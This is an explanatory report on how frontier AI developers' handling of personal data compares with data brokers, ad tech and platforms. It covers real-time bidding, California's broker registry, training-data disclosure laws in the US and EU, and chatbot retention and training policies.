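# AI developers and the surveillance data economy: how their data practices differ, where they overlap, and what confusing them does to regulation

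## What data brokers, advertising companies, platforms and AI developers do

The surveillance data economy is the trade in information about what people do, where they go and what they might buy. Data brokers collect and sell personal data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Advertising technology (ad tech) companies choose, auction, deliver and measure online advertisements. Platforms such as Facebook and Google Search collect data on their own users and sell advertisers access to those users' attention. Frontier developers, a newer kind of business, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and usually offer the public a chatbot. Examples are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. These developers also handle personal data on a very large scale, and people disagree about whether that makes them part of the surveillance data economy.

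Many users believe that AI companies sell their data as brokers do. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, analysed about 2.5 million posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, dating from December 2022 to July 2024. Users' major concerns included the sale of personal information to brokers and its use in targeted advertising. One user wrote that ChatGPT's privacy policy "literally says they will sell [users'] personal data". Another feared that insurers and lenders would buy it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed the US public more broadly. Of the 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Some critics call AI itself a surveillance technology.

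The opposite belief is that AI developers have nothing to do with the data trade because they sell software, not people's records. A reader could easily get that impression from the page *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, where OpenAI promises ChatGPT users that "we never sell your data to anyone".

### Tracking code, auctions and brokers

First-party data is what a company collects from people who use its own service. Third-party data is what a company obtains about people from someone else. A supermarket's record of its loyalty-card customers is first-party data for the supermarket and third-party data for an insurer that buys a copy.

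Much of the third-party data trade begins with tracking code. The owner of a website or app installs software from an outside company, often to measure traffic or earn money from ads. On a web page, this code can set a third-party cookie, a small file that lets the outside company recognise the same browser on other sites. *Online Advertising & Tracking*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, follows an imaginary reader called Frank through a web page. The cookies collect his location, time zone, operating system, Wi-Fi network and IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), along with the links he clicks. Brokers and advertising networks then add this to the profile they already have of him. In phone apps, plug-ins track people in a similar way using the advertising ID, a string of characters that the phone's operating system assigns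 to the device for marketers' use. Switching the ID off only partly prevents tracking, since brokers can also recognise a phone by its unusual combination of settings, called its "fingerprint".

European users at least see a consent screen. *Investigating Data Flows from Android Games* (2026) describes the options behind it as a list of purposes and a separate list of advertising partners. For each entry, the app either asks for consent or claims a "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent but allows the user to opt out.

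The data then feeds real-time bidding, an auction that takes place while the page loads. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) dates the practice to 2009; before that, advertisers bought space in bulk. Geoghegan (2025), in *What is Real Time Bidding?*, names the intermediaries, and the digital rights group EFF gives a similar account of the sequence:

1. A person opens a page or app with space for an ad. The publisher's agent, a supply-side platform, sends information about that person to an advertising exchange.
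2. The exchange puts the information into a bid request. This can include the advertising ID, IP address, device details, browsing history, interests and location, sometimes down to GPS coordinates.
3. The exchange sends copies of the request to many demand-side platforms, which bid on behalf of advertisers.
4. Each of them compares the request with what it already knows about the person, including data from brokers, and decides whether to bid.
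5. The winner's ad appears. The losers have received the same data.

According to *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025), a bid request follows either OpenRTB, a specification from the advertising trade body IAB, or Google's Authorized Buyers specification. Publishers can also query many exchanges at once, which is called header bidding, so a single page view may set off several broadcasts.

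Nobody has a firm count of how many companies receive a copy. In December 2024, staff of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, wrote that each auction could have dozens of bidders, while EFF writes of thousands. According to a May 2022 figure in *RTB online ad auctions*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), the industry exposed the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day. A January 2025 complaint to the FTC said Google's system alone made roughly 31 billion broadcasts a day about people in the US, according to EPIC's *Your work apps collect more data than you think, study finds* (2026).

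Buyers in the auction pay more for viewers they can identify, so sellers earn more by disclosing data about them. The auction also attracts companies that want the data but have no ad to place. Exchanges forbid such uses in their terms, but FTC staff noted that few, if any, technical controls enforce those terms. They cited Mobilewalla, a broker that allegedly kept data from auctions it had lost. According to EFF, about 60% of Mobilewalla's data came directly from auctions.

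Auctions are only one of a broker's sources. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 361* (2025), an analysis of a bill on broker registration, lists partnerships with other businesses, purchases from other brokers and scraping, the automated copying of web pages. To combine these data into one profile, a broker needs an identifier that appears in several sources, and the advertising ID works well for this. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc. and Venntel, Inc*, a complaint against a location broker and its subsidiary, one of Gravy's suppliers advertised a service that connects advertising IDs to names, home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. Gravy itself told clients that it would be able to match 60% of the customers on their lists to its database.

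Brokers sell data ranging from raw records to predictions. *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, gives addresses, credit histories and estimates of insurance risk as examples, and reports that some brokers offer more than 10,000 types of data. Businesses, governments and private individuals buy this data. Some use it to detect fraud or verify identities, which few people would object to, but others use it in ways the people concerned never expected. For example, General Motors sold its customers' driving data to brokers without explicit consent. The brokers turned the data into risk scores and sold them to car insurers, and many owners in effect learned of this from their premiums.

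A platform has less reason to sell the records themselves. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* notes that Google, Meta, Amazon and LinkedIn run their own advertising systems using what they know about their users. An advertiser chooses search words or describes an audience, then pays the platform to place the ad in front of matching users. The platform keeps the data and can use it again for the next advertiser, so it would give up its main advantage by selling the records outright.

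### What a frontier developer takes in and sells

One of a frontier developer's two main inputs is training data, the text, images and other material from which a model learns. OpenAI takes some of its training data from the public internet, where much of the material is about identifiable people. In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI describes the personal information in its training data as incidental. It says it filters out sites that aggregate personal information and uses training data to build a model's abilities, not profiles of individuals. Outsiders have few ways to check these statements.

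AI developers also collect first-party data from the people who use their chatbots. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (version of 18 May 2026) covers names, contact and payment details, IP addresses, device identifiers, approximate location, and everything a user types or uploads. OpenAI may train its models on that content unless the user opts out. Business customers have separate agreements.

AI developers' product is a model that answers questions, writes text or does tasks. Individuals pay for it by subscription, companies pay for business accounts, and software developers pay to build the model into their own products. Advertisers also pay, since ChatGPT now shows ads to people on its Free and Go plans. Unlike a data broker's customers, who pay to learn about a particular person or group, ChatGPT subscribers pay for help with tasks. The personal data involved is used to build the model or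 generated as people use it.

Despite this difference in business, AI developers also take part in the data economy. Like other consumer companies, OpenAI advertises, and it gives marketing partners some data about its users to find likely customers on other companies' sites. According to an OpenAI help page, the identifiers include a cookie ID, an IP address, or a hashed (scrambled) email address or phone number, which a partner can match against its own accounts. OpenAI states that it does not "sell" personal data and acknowledges that some state laws call this practice "sharing". California treats selling and sharing as separate legal categories, so both statements can be true.

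AI developers may also buy data from brokers. In California's 2026 registry, Gueorguieva and colleagues found 32 brokers that sell data to developers of generative AI. Little is known about what the developers do with it.

### A clinic visit and a chatbot question

Suppose a person reads a free news app in the waiting room of a cancer clinic. That evening they search the web for the drug the doctor mentioned, then ask a chatbot about its side effects. Such questions are fairly common; in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 20% of US adults said they used chatbots for medical advice. Four companies could now hold data that hints at the person's illness.

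| | What it would hold | What it makes from it | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location broker | Time and coordinates of the visit, with the phone's advertising ID | A list of phones present at the clinic, or an audience "segment" | The list or the raw coordinates, to commercial and government customers |
| Ad exchange | The news app's bid request: app, device, IP address, perhaps GPS position | An auction for one ad space | A copy of the request, to winning and losing bidders |
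| Platform | The search, with the user's account and earlier searches | Ads that match the search words, and a record that may guide later ads | Ad placements, to advertisers; the search history stays in-house |
| Chatbot developer | The question in the person's own words, with account details and approximate location | An answer; possibly training data; on some plans, a basis for choosing ads | Data to service providers, and to authorities when the law requires it |

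The broker's row closely follows the FTC's allegations against Gravy. According to the FTC, Gravy's coordinates were precise to about one metre, enough to tell which room a phone was in. The company offered more than 1,100 audience segments, and for one customer it drew a digital boundary around breast cancer events and identified attendees' phones. Its subsidiary Venntel sold location data to public sector customers such as government contractors. In an earlier case, against the broker Kochava, the FTC examined a data sample that almost anyone could obtain until at least June 2022. The sample held a week of movements from more than 61 million devices, and the FTC alleged that a buyer could use it to identify visitors to reproductive health clinics. The FTC has since barred Gravy from selling sensitive location data, but the trade continues. Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices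 Unmasked* (2026) found that about 110 brokers on California's 2026 registry report gathering precise location.

The chatbot developer arguably holds the most revealing record of the four. A phone at a cancer clinic might belong to a nurse, a courier or a patient's daughter, but a user who types "my oncologist has put me on this drug" leaves little to infer, and the account has a name attached. The developer does not learn of the clinic visit unless the user mentions it or shares a precise location, and it does not ordinarily offer the message to strangers, as the broker does with the phone's coordinates. Much of the argument about AI and privacy confuses how sensitive a record is with how widely it is shared.

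### Comparing practices

The table's rows describe practices, and a single company can appear in several of them. Google would fill three of the four rows, since it runs an advertising exchange and tools for both buyers and sellers of ads, and also owns the largest search engine and the Gemini chatbot. Meta sells advertising on Facebook and offers Meta AI. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports on a comparison of six chatbot developers' privacy policies, and four of the six (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) have their own advertising businesses. Well-known companies can also be registered as data brokers. Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026) names General Motors and T-Mobile among the more than 500 on the state's registry. Legal definitions vary from state to state, and *The Boundaries of Data Brokerage*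 (Francis, 2026) finds little consensus on who counts as a broker. The broadest reading of the term covers anyone who buys or sells data, while the narrowest covers hardly anyone.

It is more useful to ask the same questions of each practice:

- Where does the data come from? A user who types a question knows that the chatbot company receives it. Most people in a broker's files have never heard of the broker.
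- What does it become? A broker's record remains a record about someone. Training turns text into model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and how much of any one person survives in them is a technical question.
- Who receives it? The answer may be a contractor working under instructions, an advertiser that gets a placement and no file, or anyone who joins an auction.
- Can the person have it deleted? Californians can send one request to every registered broker through a state website called DROP, and since August 2026 the brokers have had to process those requests. OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions that include legal duties and content it has already stripped of identity for training. For copies of a bid request that have gone out to losing bidders, no comparable recall exists.
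- Who pays? A company that lives on subscriptions can afford to keep its users' data to itself. One that lives on selling records cannot, and one that sells advertising has a reason to learn more about its users even if it never sells a record.

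## How personal data gets into training data

AI developers crawl the web for training data, license it from publishers, take it from their own users, commission it from vendors and obtain private datasets from other companies. OpenAI used all of these sources for one recent model, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires. The training data included more than 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of words) of text and more than a billion images. A collection of that size is bound to contain personal data, even if no one sought it.

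Personal data usually gets into training data without the developer seeking it. A developer wants a clear explanation or a photo of a street, and someone's name or face comes with it. Data brokers' customers, by contrast, are generally paying for identity. Broker sales to AI developers are therefore the most direct evidence that the two industries overlap, although there is little public record of those sales.

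### Crawling the public web

A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. OpenAI runs one named GPTBot, and Anthropic runs ClaudeBot. OpenAI also uses text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages. In a notice for people who do not use its products, Anthropic acknowledges that the material it gathers includes names, contact information and "work or biographical details".

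A site's owner can tell crawlers to stay away by posting instructions in a file called robots.txt. OpenAI and Anthropic say that their crawlers obey this file and do not enter password-protected pages. Google offers publishers a similar control for its Gemini models. These controls give no choice to the people a page describes. If a running club posts race results with names and ages, the club can block OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, by adding two lines to robots.txt, but the runners have no way to block it themselves and will probably never learn that it visited.

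Asking the developer afterwards may not help much. Anthropic's help page on privacy requests says it does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals, which limits its ability to find what it holds about someone who asks. It suggests that people send details such as screenshots, prompts or web addresses. A data broker can look a person up because it organizes its data by person. Anthropic does not, which is better for privacy in most respects but makes it hard for the runner to find out whether the training data includes the race results.

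Critics object that nobody asks these people for consent. Sherman (2025), in *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee*, argues that developers avoid the question by calling mass scraping necessary for building language models. Sherman writes that, by the same reasoning, photographing every American could be called necessary for building a national facial recognition system. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because identifying people is the purpose of such a system but not of a language model. Sherman's logic is still sound, because needing a method to make a product doesn't show that the product is worth it.

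Developers filter what they collect. OpenAI says that it uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information", but doesn't say how much they remove. Anthropic describes steps that make a model less likely to repeat its training text, such as deleting duplicate passages and randomising some sequences. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro, describes filters for quality, safety and illegal content but none for personal data. Google may still filter personal data, since the form it filled in has no question about this.

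Outsiders can test such filters only on published datasets. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that academic researchers had assembled from Common Crawl. They searched about 0.1% of it for personal data and found thousands of identity documents, such as passports, driving licences and credit cards, and more than 800 job application documents. To confirm that documents belonged to real people, they checked some against LinkedIn and other web pages. The dataset's creators had used software to blur faces, but the auditors estimated that about 102 million remained visible in the full collection.

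CommonPool's creators tried to protect people, but their filter missed a very large number of faces. A frontier developer may well filter better than an academic project with a small budget, but CommonPool came from the same archive that OpenAI lists as a source of text. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) describes a worse case, in which researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used set of training images. The public knows about it only because outsiders could inspect the dataset, which they cannot do with the training data for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini.

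### Licensed archives and platforms' own posts

Some useful text is not on the open web, and OpenAI reports partnerships that can give it access to non-public material "such as archives and metadata". When asked on the EU form whether it had signed commercial licensing agreements, OpenAI ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no", explaining that its partnerships also cover things like displaying partners' content to users.

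A newspaper's archive is full of named people, in court reports, wedding notices and obituaries. A developer's licence to use the archive settles the copyright, which belongs to the publisher or the writer. Someone whose bankruptcy was reported in the local paper in 1994 has no part in the deal and no reason to hear of it. The person's identity mattered to the original story but matters little to the developer, which wants well-edited prose and reliable facts. OpenAI mentions its filter for personal information under public datasets and user data but not under partner content, though the same filter may apply there.

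Books also contain personal data about people other than their authors. Anthropic lists "physical texts" among its sources, and Johnston writes in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that the company hired someone in 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning. Authors have learned of such practices, partly from lawsuits, and some can claim compensation, but the people they write about, such as an ex-husband in a memoir, usually don't find out.

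Companies with large platforms can also train on what their users post. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would use public posts and comments by adults in the EU to train its models. It excluded private messages and sent users a notice with a link to an objection form. These users were more likely to know about the training than people whose data was collected by a crawler. But the notices went to account holders, whose posts may well be about a sister, colleague or neighbour who has no account.

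Google describes its data sources more broadly. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes the original documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, which lists data "collected from users of Google products and services". Google gives one example in its later EU summary, chats with its Gemini apps, and does not say which other products it draws on. A consumer service can also pass its users' data to a separate AI company, as the dating site OkCupid did when it gave photos to Clarifai, an image-recognition company.

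### Data vendors and brokers

Specialist vendors make training data to order. OpenAI says that it and its vendors worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work for GPT-6 Astra. The people who write these examples are paid and know what the examples are for. Unless they copy from real files, the examples should contain little personal data about anyone else.

Other suppliers sell material that already exists. Anthropic's sources include "non-public datasets obtained from businesses", which could mean anything from mathematics exercises to customer service transcripts. The exercises would raise no privacy problem, but the transcripts could put customers' personal data into a training set without their knowledge. Google says the private datasets it obtained for Gemini 3 Pro cover subjects including "educational materials, scientific reasoning, and mathematics",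 which suggests it was looking for material that teaches skills.

Few of these suppliers would count as data brokers under California law. A company that writes physics problems does not sell personal information. A retailer that sells transcripts of its customers' calls does sell personal information, but it is not a broker because it deals with those customers directly.

Companies that do qualify as brokers now provide some direct evidence. Since 2026, an amendment called SB 361 has required them to report, when they register, whether they have sold personal data to developers of generative AI or shared it with them. In the current registry, which covers activity in 2025, Gueorguieva and colleagues found 32 brokers selling to such developers. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) put the number of registered brokers at about 570 in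 May, which makes the share about 5.6%. The total changes as the state updates the list, but any total between 500 and 600 would give a share between 5% and 6.5%.

The names of some of these brokers give an idea of what they trade in. EPIC's *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026) lists 33 brokers that reported sales to, or sharing with, governments or companies in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Nine of them also reported AI developers as recipients:

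- Brandwatch, Meltwater and Socialgist monitor social media and news.
- Moody's and PitchBook sell financial and company data.
- Clay Labs and Warmly help sales teams find and research customers.
- Similarweb measures traffic to websites.
- MaxMind estimates where an IP address is located.

None of the nine companies reported collecting precise location, the kind of data involved in the clinic cases. But EPIC picked them because of their foreign customers, so they may not be typical of the 32.

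The *California Data Broker Registry*, published by the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, lists the data each broker reports collecting separately from the recipients it reports. Similarweb, for instance, reported collecting government ID numbers and citizenship data, and it reported an AI developer as a recipient, but this doesn't show that the developer received the ID numbers. The registration questions don't ask for buyers' names or the amount of data sold. The category "GenAI developer" is also broad enough to include a ten-person start-up, so the registry doesn't show whether any of the buyers was a frontier developer.

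Even a confirmed sale to OpenAI or Google would not prove that the data went into training. A developer might use MaxMind's estimates to catch fraudulent sign-ups, look up PitchBook's company records when a user asks about an investor, or use a list of contacts to sell its own software.

The count may also be wrong. After EPIC published its list, seven of the 33 brokers told it that they had no relevant foreign customers and that their registry entries contained errors. Two of the seven, Clay Labs and Warmly, are among the nine above. Neither disputed its entry on AI developers, but those entries could be mistaken too. EPIC also points out that brokers may have failed to report some sales.

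Most registered brokers have not fully met earlier reporting duties. In *Privacy Without Remedy*, Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026) checked the websites of all 522 brokers registered in 2025 for the required figures on privacy requests. Only 9% had published all of them, and 45% had published none. Some brokers may not have registered at all. Michael Macko, the California privacy agency's deputy director of enforcement, said he was "not convinced" that the registry includes every company that should be there (Bloomberg Government, *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers*, 2026).

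Unless all 32 entries are mistakes, some brokers supplied personal data to some AI developers in 2025, so the two industries have some connection. The entries are not evidence that ChatGPT or Claude was trained on brokers' files.

### What developers have to disclose

Data sellers do not have to name their buyers, but two laws require developers to publish information about their training data. One of them, California's AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. It requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets, covering 12 topics that include the datasets' sources or owners and whether they contain personal information.

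The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for general-purpose models, with a standard template. The rule has applied to newly released models since August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The template has questions about user data and about private datasets from third parties "such as data obtained from providers of private databases, or data intermediaries", but none about personal data as such.

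The answers give little detail. The table below compares three developers. It draws on OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* and its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's notice to non-users, and Google's EU summary for Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Personal data | Data from other companies | User data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "some of our data may include personal information" | Private data "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts"; no supplier named | Conversations with ChatGPT and Codex, unless the user opts out |
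| Anthropic | Some material "will incidentally contain personal information"; not sold or used for profiles | Datasets "that we purchase" or obtain by agreement; no supplier named | Chats from users who opted in, feedback, and content flagged for breaking the rules |
| Google | Not addressed, apart from user data | Datasets on education, science and mathematics; no supplier named | Data from Google products, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps" |

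Meta and xAI appear no more forthcoming to outside reviewers. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* lists Meta among the companies that answered "yes" to training on user data. Johnston describes xAI's California disclosure as similarly vague to OpenAI's. Mondaq reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all posted California documentation, in varying detail, by 1 January.

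Johnston criticizes Anthropic's California disclosure most harshly, even though it was the longest of those he compared. The law requires developers to say whether their datasets include aggregate consumer information. Anthropic answered that they may, "to the extent such information is present" in web content or acquired datasets, which would be true of any dataset. It put the size of its training data at "billions of tokens", when Meta had already used 15 trillion for a model in 2024. Johnston believes Anthropic had its own chatbot write the document, citing its style and the result of an AI detector. Whether the content is accurate matters more, and several points are too vague to check.

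OpenAI's two disclosures give start dates that are difficult to reconcile. In its California disclosure, the company says it began collecting data in about 2018. On the EU form, it says its crawled data dates from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. The earlier date may refer to older archives, but OpenAI does not explain the difference.

The EU template gets somewhat more information from companies than California's open-ended request does. According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026), neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named any datasets in its first California disclosure. On the EU form, OpenAI named Common Crawl and answered "yes" to the question about private datasets. That question mentions "data intermediaries", which readers might take to mean data brokers, only as an example, so a company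 that had bought nothing except a database of chemistry papers could also have to answer "yes". The template does not require developers to name private datasets that are not already publicly known, so nobody outside these companies can match the 32 sellers in California's registry to their buyers.

Developers have a reason for saying so little about their training data. According to an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, cited by PYMNTS, companies regard how they select and treat this data as some of their most valuable know-how, and fear that competitors could copy it. Open Future doubts this, arguing that the major developers all train on much the same public material, so a proper summary would reveal no real secret. That may be right about web pages, but it is less convincing about private datasets, since a developer may have bought data its competitors do not have. For privacy, though,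 the competitive details matter less than basic facts such as whether a dataset contains records about identifiable people and where the supplier got them. A developer could publish those facts without revealing how it trains its models.

xAI has gone to court over the California law. It sued the state on 29 December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 forces it to reveal trade secrets, compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and is unconstitutionally vague. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. As a commentary on Mondaq stresses, this did not settle whether the law is constitutional. The judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, gives July 2026 as the deadline for California's response and for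 briefs from outside groups. Whitmer and Rashkovich, who filed one of these briefs, warn that a victory for xAI would give other companies a way to attack every state law on AI transparency. Even if the law survives, Mondaq notes that it contains no specific penalty for ignoring it.

European regulators have stronger powers, and companies have responded, though slowly. In March 2026, seven months after the EU rule took effect, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no training data summaries from leading developers. They suspected that companies were taking advantage of the delay before the European Commission could enforce the rule. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. By then or soon after, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google,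 Meta and xAI had all published summaries for at least some of their models.

*GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 training-data summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one. It grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In the same order, Gemini 3 Pro received a C+ and a C, xAI's Grok 4.5 two Cs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark a C and a D+ each. Apertus, an open model from a Swiss public research project, received an A and an A+.

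The comparison with Apertus shows that a useful summary of training data is possible, but it slightly favors the open developers, because data is easier to disclose when all of it is already public. According to Maynard, Apertus and two other open or European models used no user data, no commercially licensed data and no crawlers of their own.

The EU's AI Office is investigating whether companies' summaries comply, according to the tracker. It can act against a developer whose summary is missing or inadequate. It is harder to establish whether a completed summary is accurate because, as Maynard notes, no outside auditor checks the answers. The template also has no question about how much data came from each source, so a developer that bought one small dataset would tick the same "yes" as one that bought thousands.

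## What chatbot users hand over and how long it is kept

Developers publish more about their users' chats than about the rest of their training data, partly because California requires companies to tell consumers what personal information they collect and why. The information is scattered, though. To learn what OpenAI did with a ChatGPT conversation in 2025, a user had to read its privacy policy, a data processing addendum and four pages of frequently asked questions.

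### Six developers' policies in May 2025

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, examines 28 documents covering six US developers' chatbots: Amazon's Nova, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT. By some estimates, these chatbots together have nearly 90% of the US market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened accounts to find the notices that new users see. They sorted the contents by hand into categories drawn mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's work.

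The researchers' main finding was that all six developers appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in Nova's chat window saying that the company may review and keep users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". The inference is reasonable, but their summary table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified".

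The table and the text are inconsistent on other points too. According to the text, Google and Meta offered no clear way to opt out of training, but the table lists one for Google. Gemini did at least have temporary chats, which Google does not use for training. The text also states that OpenAI and Google may train on images users upload, while the table has "Not Specified" for OpenAI and "No" for Google. According to OpenAI's current help page, the company may train on prompts, answers, images and files, depending on the user's settings.

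King and colleagues write that every developer appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks, but their table marks only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so. "Indefinitely" also covers very different practices. OpenAI keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, much as an email service keeps old messages. Meta said it keeps information "as long as we need it", which leaves the decision to Meta. The table has "No" for Anthropic, but Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives no expiry date for a chat that the user leaves in place, so Claude and ChatGPT differ less on this point than the table suggests.

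The study also reports that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Of the four, only Google had an explicit policy, and it used the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers reasoned that a company probably trains on teenagers' chats if it accepts teenagers and mentions no special treatment for them. That may well be right, but the companies did not state it, and the premise is doubtful for Amazon, since the study's table lists Nova as not accepting under-18s. Microsoft accepted teenagers but said it did not train on their chats. Anthropic did not allow under-18s, though it did not check ages at sign-up.

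People sometimes read chats as well. Google and OpenAI disclosed that human reviewers may see conversations, and Google kept reviewed chats for three years, disconnected from the user's account. Contractors working for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information identifying users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats. According to OpenAI's current help page, authorised staff or contractors may read a chat to investigate abuse or security incidents, help a user who asks for support, handle legal matters or improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these reasons.

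Removing names before training reduces the risk, but only Microsoft described in any detail what it removed from chats, including names, phone numbers and addresses. It also said it blurred faces in images. OpenAI and Anthropic said they may de-identify data, and the other three made no commitment. Even thorough removal of names may not hide who wrote a chat. If a user names her small town and asks how to handle harassment as its only female firefighter, her neighbours could identify her from the question alone.

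### Anthropic's new default

Until September 2025, Anthropic was the exception among the six. An earlier version of its *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on a chat unless the user had opted in or reported the chat, or Anthropic's safety systems had flagged it. The company then announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users who had not decided by 8 October 2025 had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

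Anthropic presents this as a choice to allow training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classifies it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms permit training unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions are partly right. Anthropic asks every user, which is better than hiding a setting in a menu, but under its terms, leaving the setting unchanged counts as permission. The company also announced the change by email and pop-up rather than loosening its terms quietly, which the FTC has warned AI companies against doing.

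If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep de-identified copies of their chats for up to five years. This applies to new chats and to any old ones the user resumes. If the user later turns the setting off, Anthropic will leave their old and new chats out of future training, but it will not remove them from models it has already trained or from training runs in progress.

Other retention periods apply whatever the user chooses. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat for breaking its rules, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the scores those systems assign for up to seven. It keeps feedback, such as a thumbs-down on an answer, for five years.

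### Data from outside the chat window

Google made a larger change to Search. Euronews (2026) reported in July that the company was expanding the images, files and recordings it collects through Search and can use to train AI. The new setting, Search Services History, also covers Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News. A person who photographs a rash with Google Lens, or practises Spanish aloud in Translate, may be adding to Google's training data.

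According to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*, the new setting is on for anyone who had previously let Google save their web and app activity. Most users therefore did not make a new choice about it. Google says that it disconnects the data from the person's account before training, filters out a broad range of identifying and sensitive information, and asks permission before human reviewers see images or recordings. These commitments are more specific than those King and colleagues found in Google's policies a year earlier, but they apply to Search and not to Gemini, which has its own settings.

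At first, people who wanted to keep their Google searches out of training had to stop saving their search history. On 30 November 2026, Google announced a control that lets people refuse training and keep their history (*We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, 2026). It is unclear how the control appears to users, but Schwartz believes it is a checkbox about the "review of saved media" (*Google Lets You Opt Out Of AI Training For Google Search History*, 2026). That wording sounds more like permission for human review of images and recordings than a general opt-out from training.

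Google excludes Google Photos from the new policy and says it does not train directly on Gmail inboxes or photo libraries. But users can connect these services to Search, which then uses excerpts from emails and inferences from photos to answer questions. Google may train its models on data from connected apps, so its promise about Gmail rules out only direct training on the inbox.

OpenAI went further into users' computers in August 2026 with an optional ChatGPT feature called Computer History. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* describes how it works on a Mac:

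1. The feature records clicks, keystrokes, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps. It takes no screenshots and records no sound, and it ignores private browsing.
2. The Mac stores these events in temporary files for 48 hours. OpenAI processes them on its servers and says it does not keep them afterwards unless the law requires it.
3. The result is a set of memory files on the Mac, in unencrypted text, which ChatGPT can search when the user asks about earlier work.

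OpenAI does not train on the memory files. But if ChatGPT includes part of one in a later chat, that chat may become training data, depending on the user's ordinary settings. The feature can also capture other people's words, so OpenAI advises against using it with communication apps unless everyone involved has agreed.

OpenAI's Computer History has stronger consent rules than Google's search setting. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, the feature is off by default, users choose which apps and websites to include, and a company's administrator must grant access before employees can turn it on. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI initially did not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI has since made it available to business users there.

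Anthropic has widened its collection too. Its privacy policy of 8 July 2026 covers apps that users connect to Claude and treats whatever Claude retrieves from them as part of the user's input, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The setting that controls whether typed messages are used for training presumably applies to this material as well. The policy also allows Anthropic to ask for proof of age or identity, which may involve an identity document and a scan of the user's face. This could help with the lack of age checks that King and colleagues noticed, but it would mean collecting more sensitive data.

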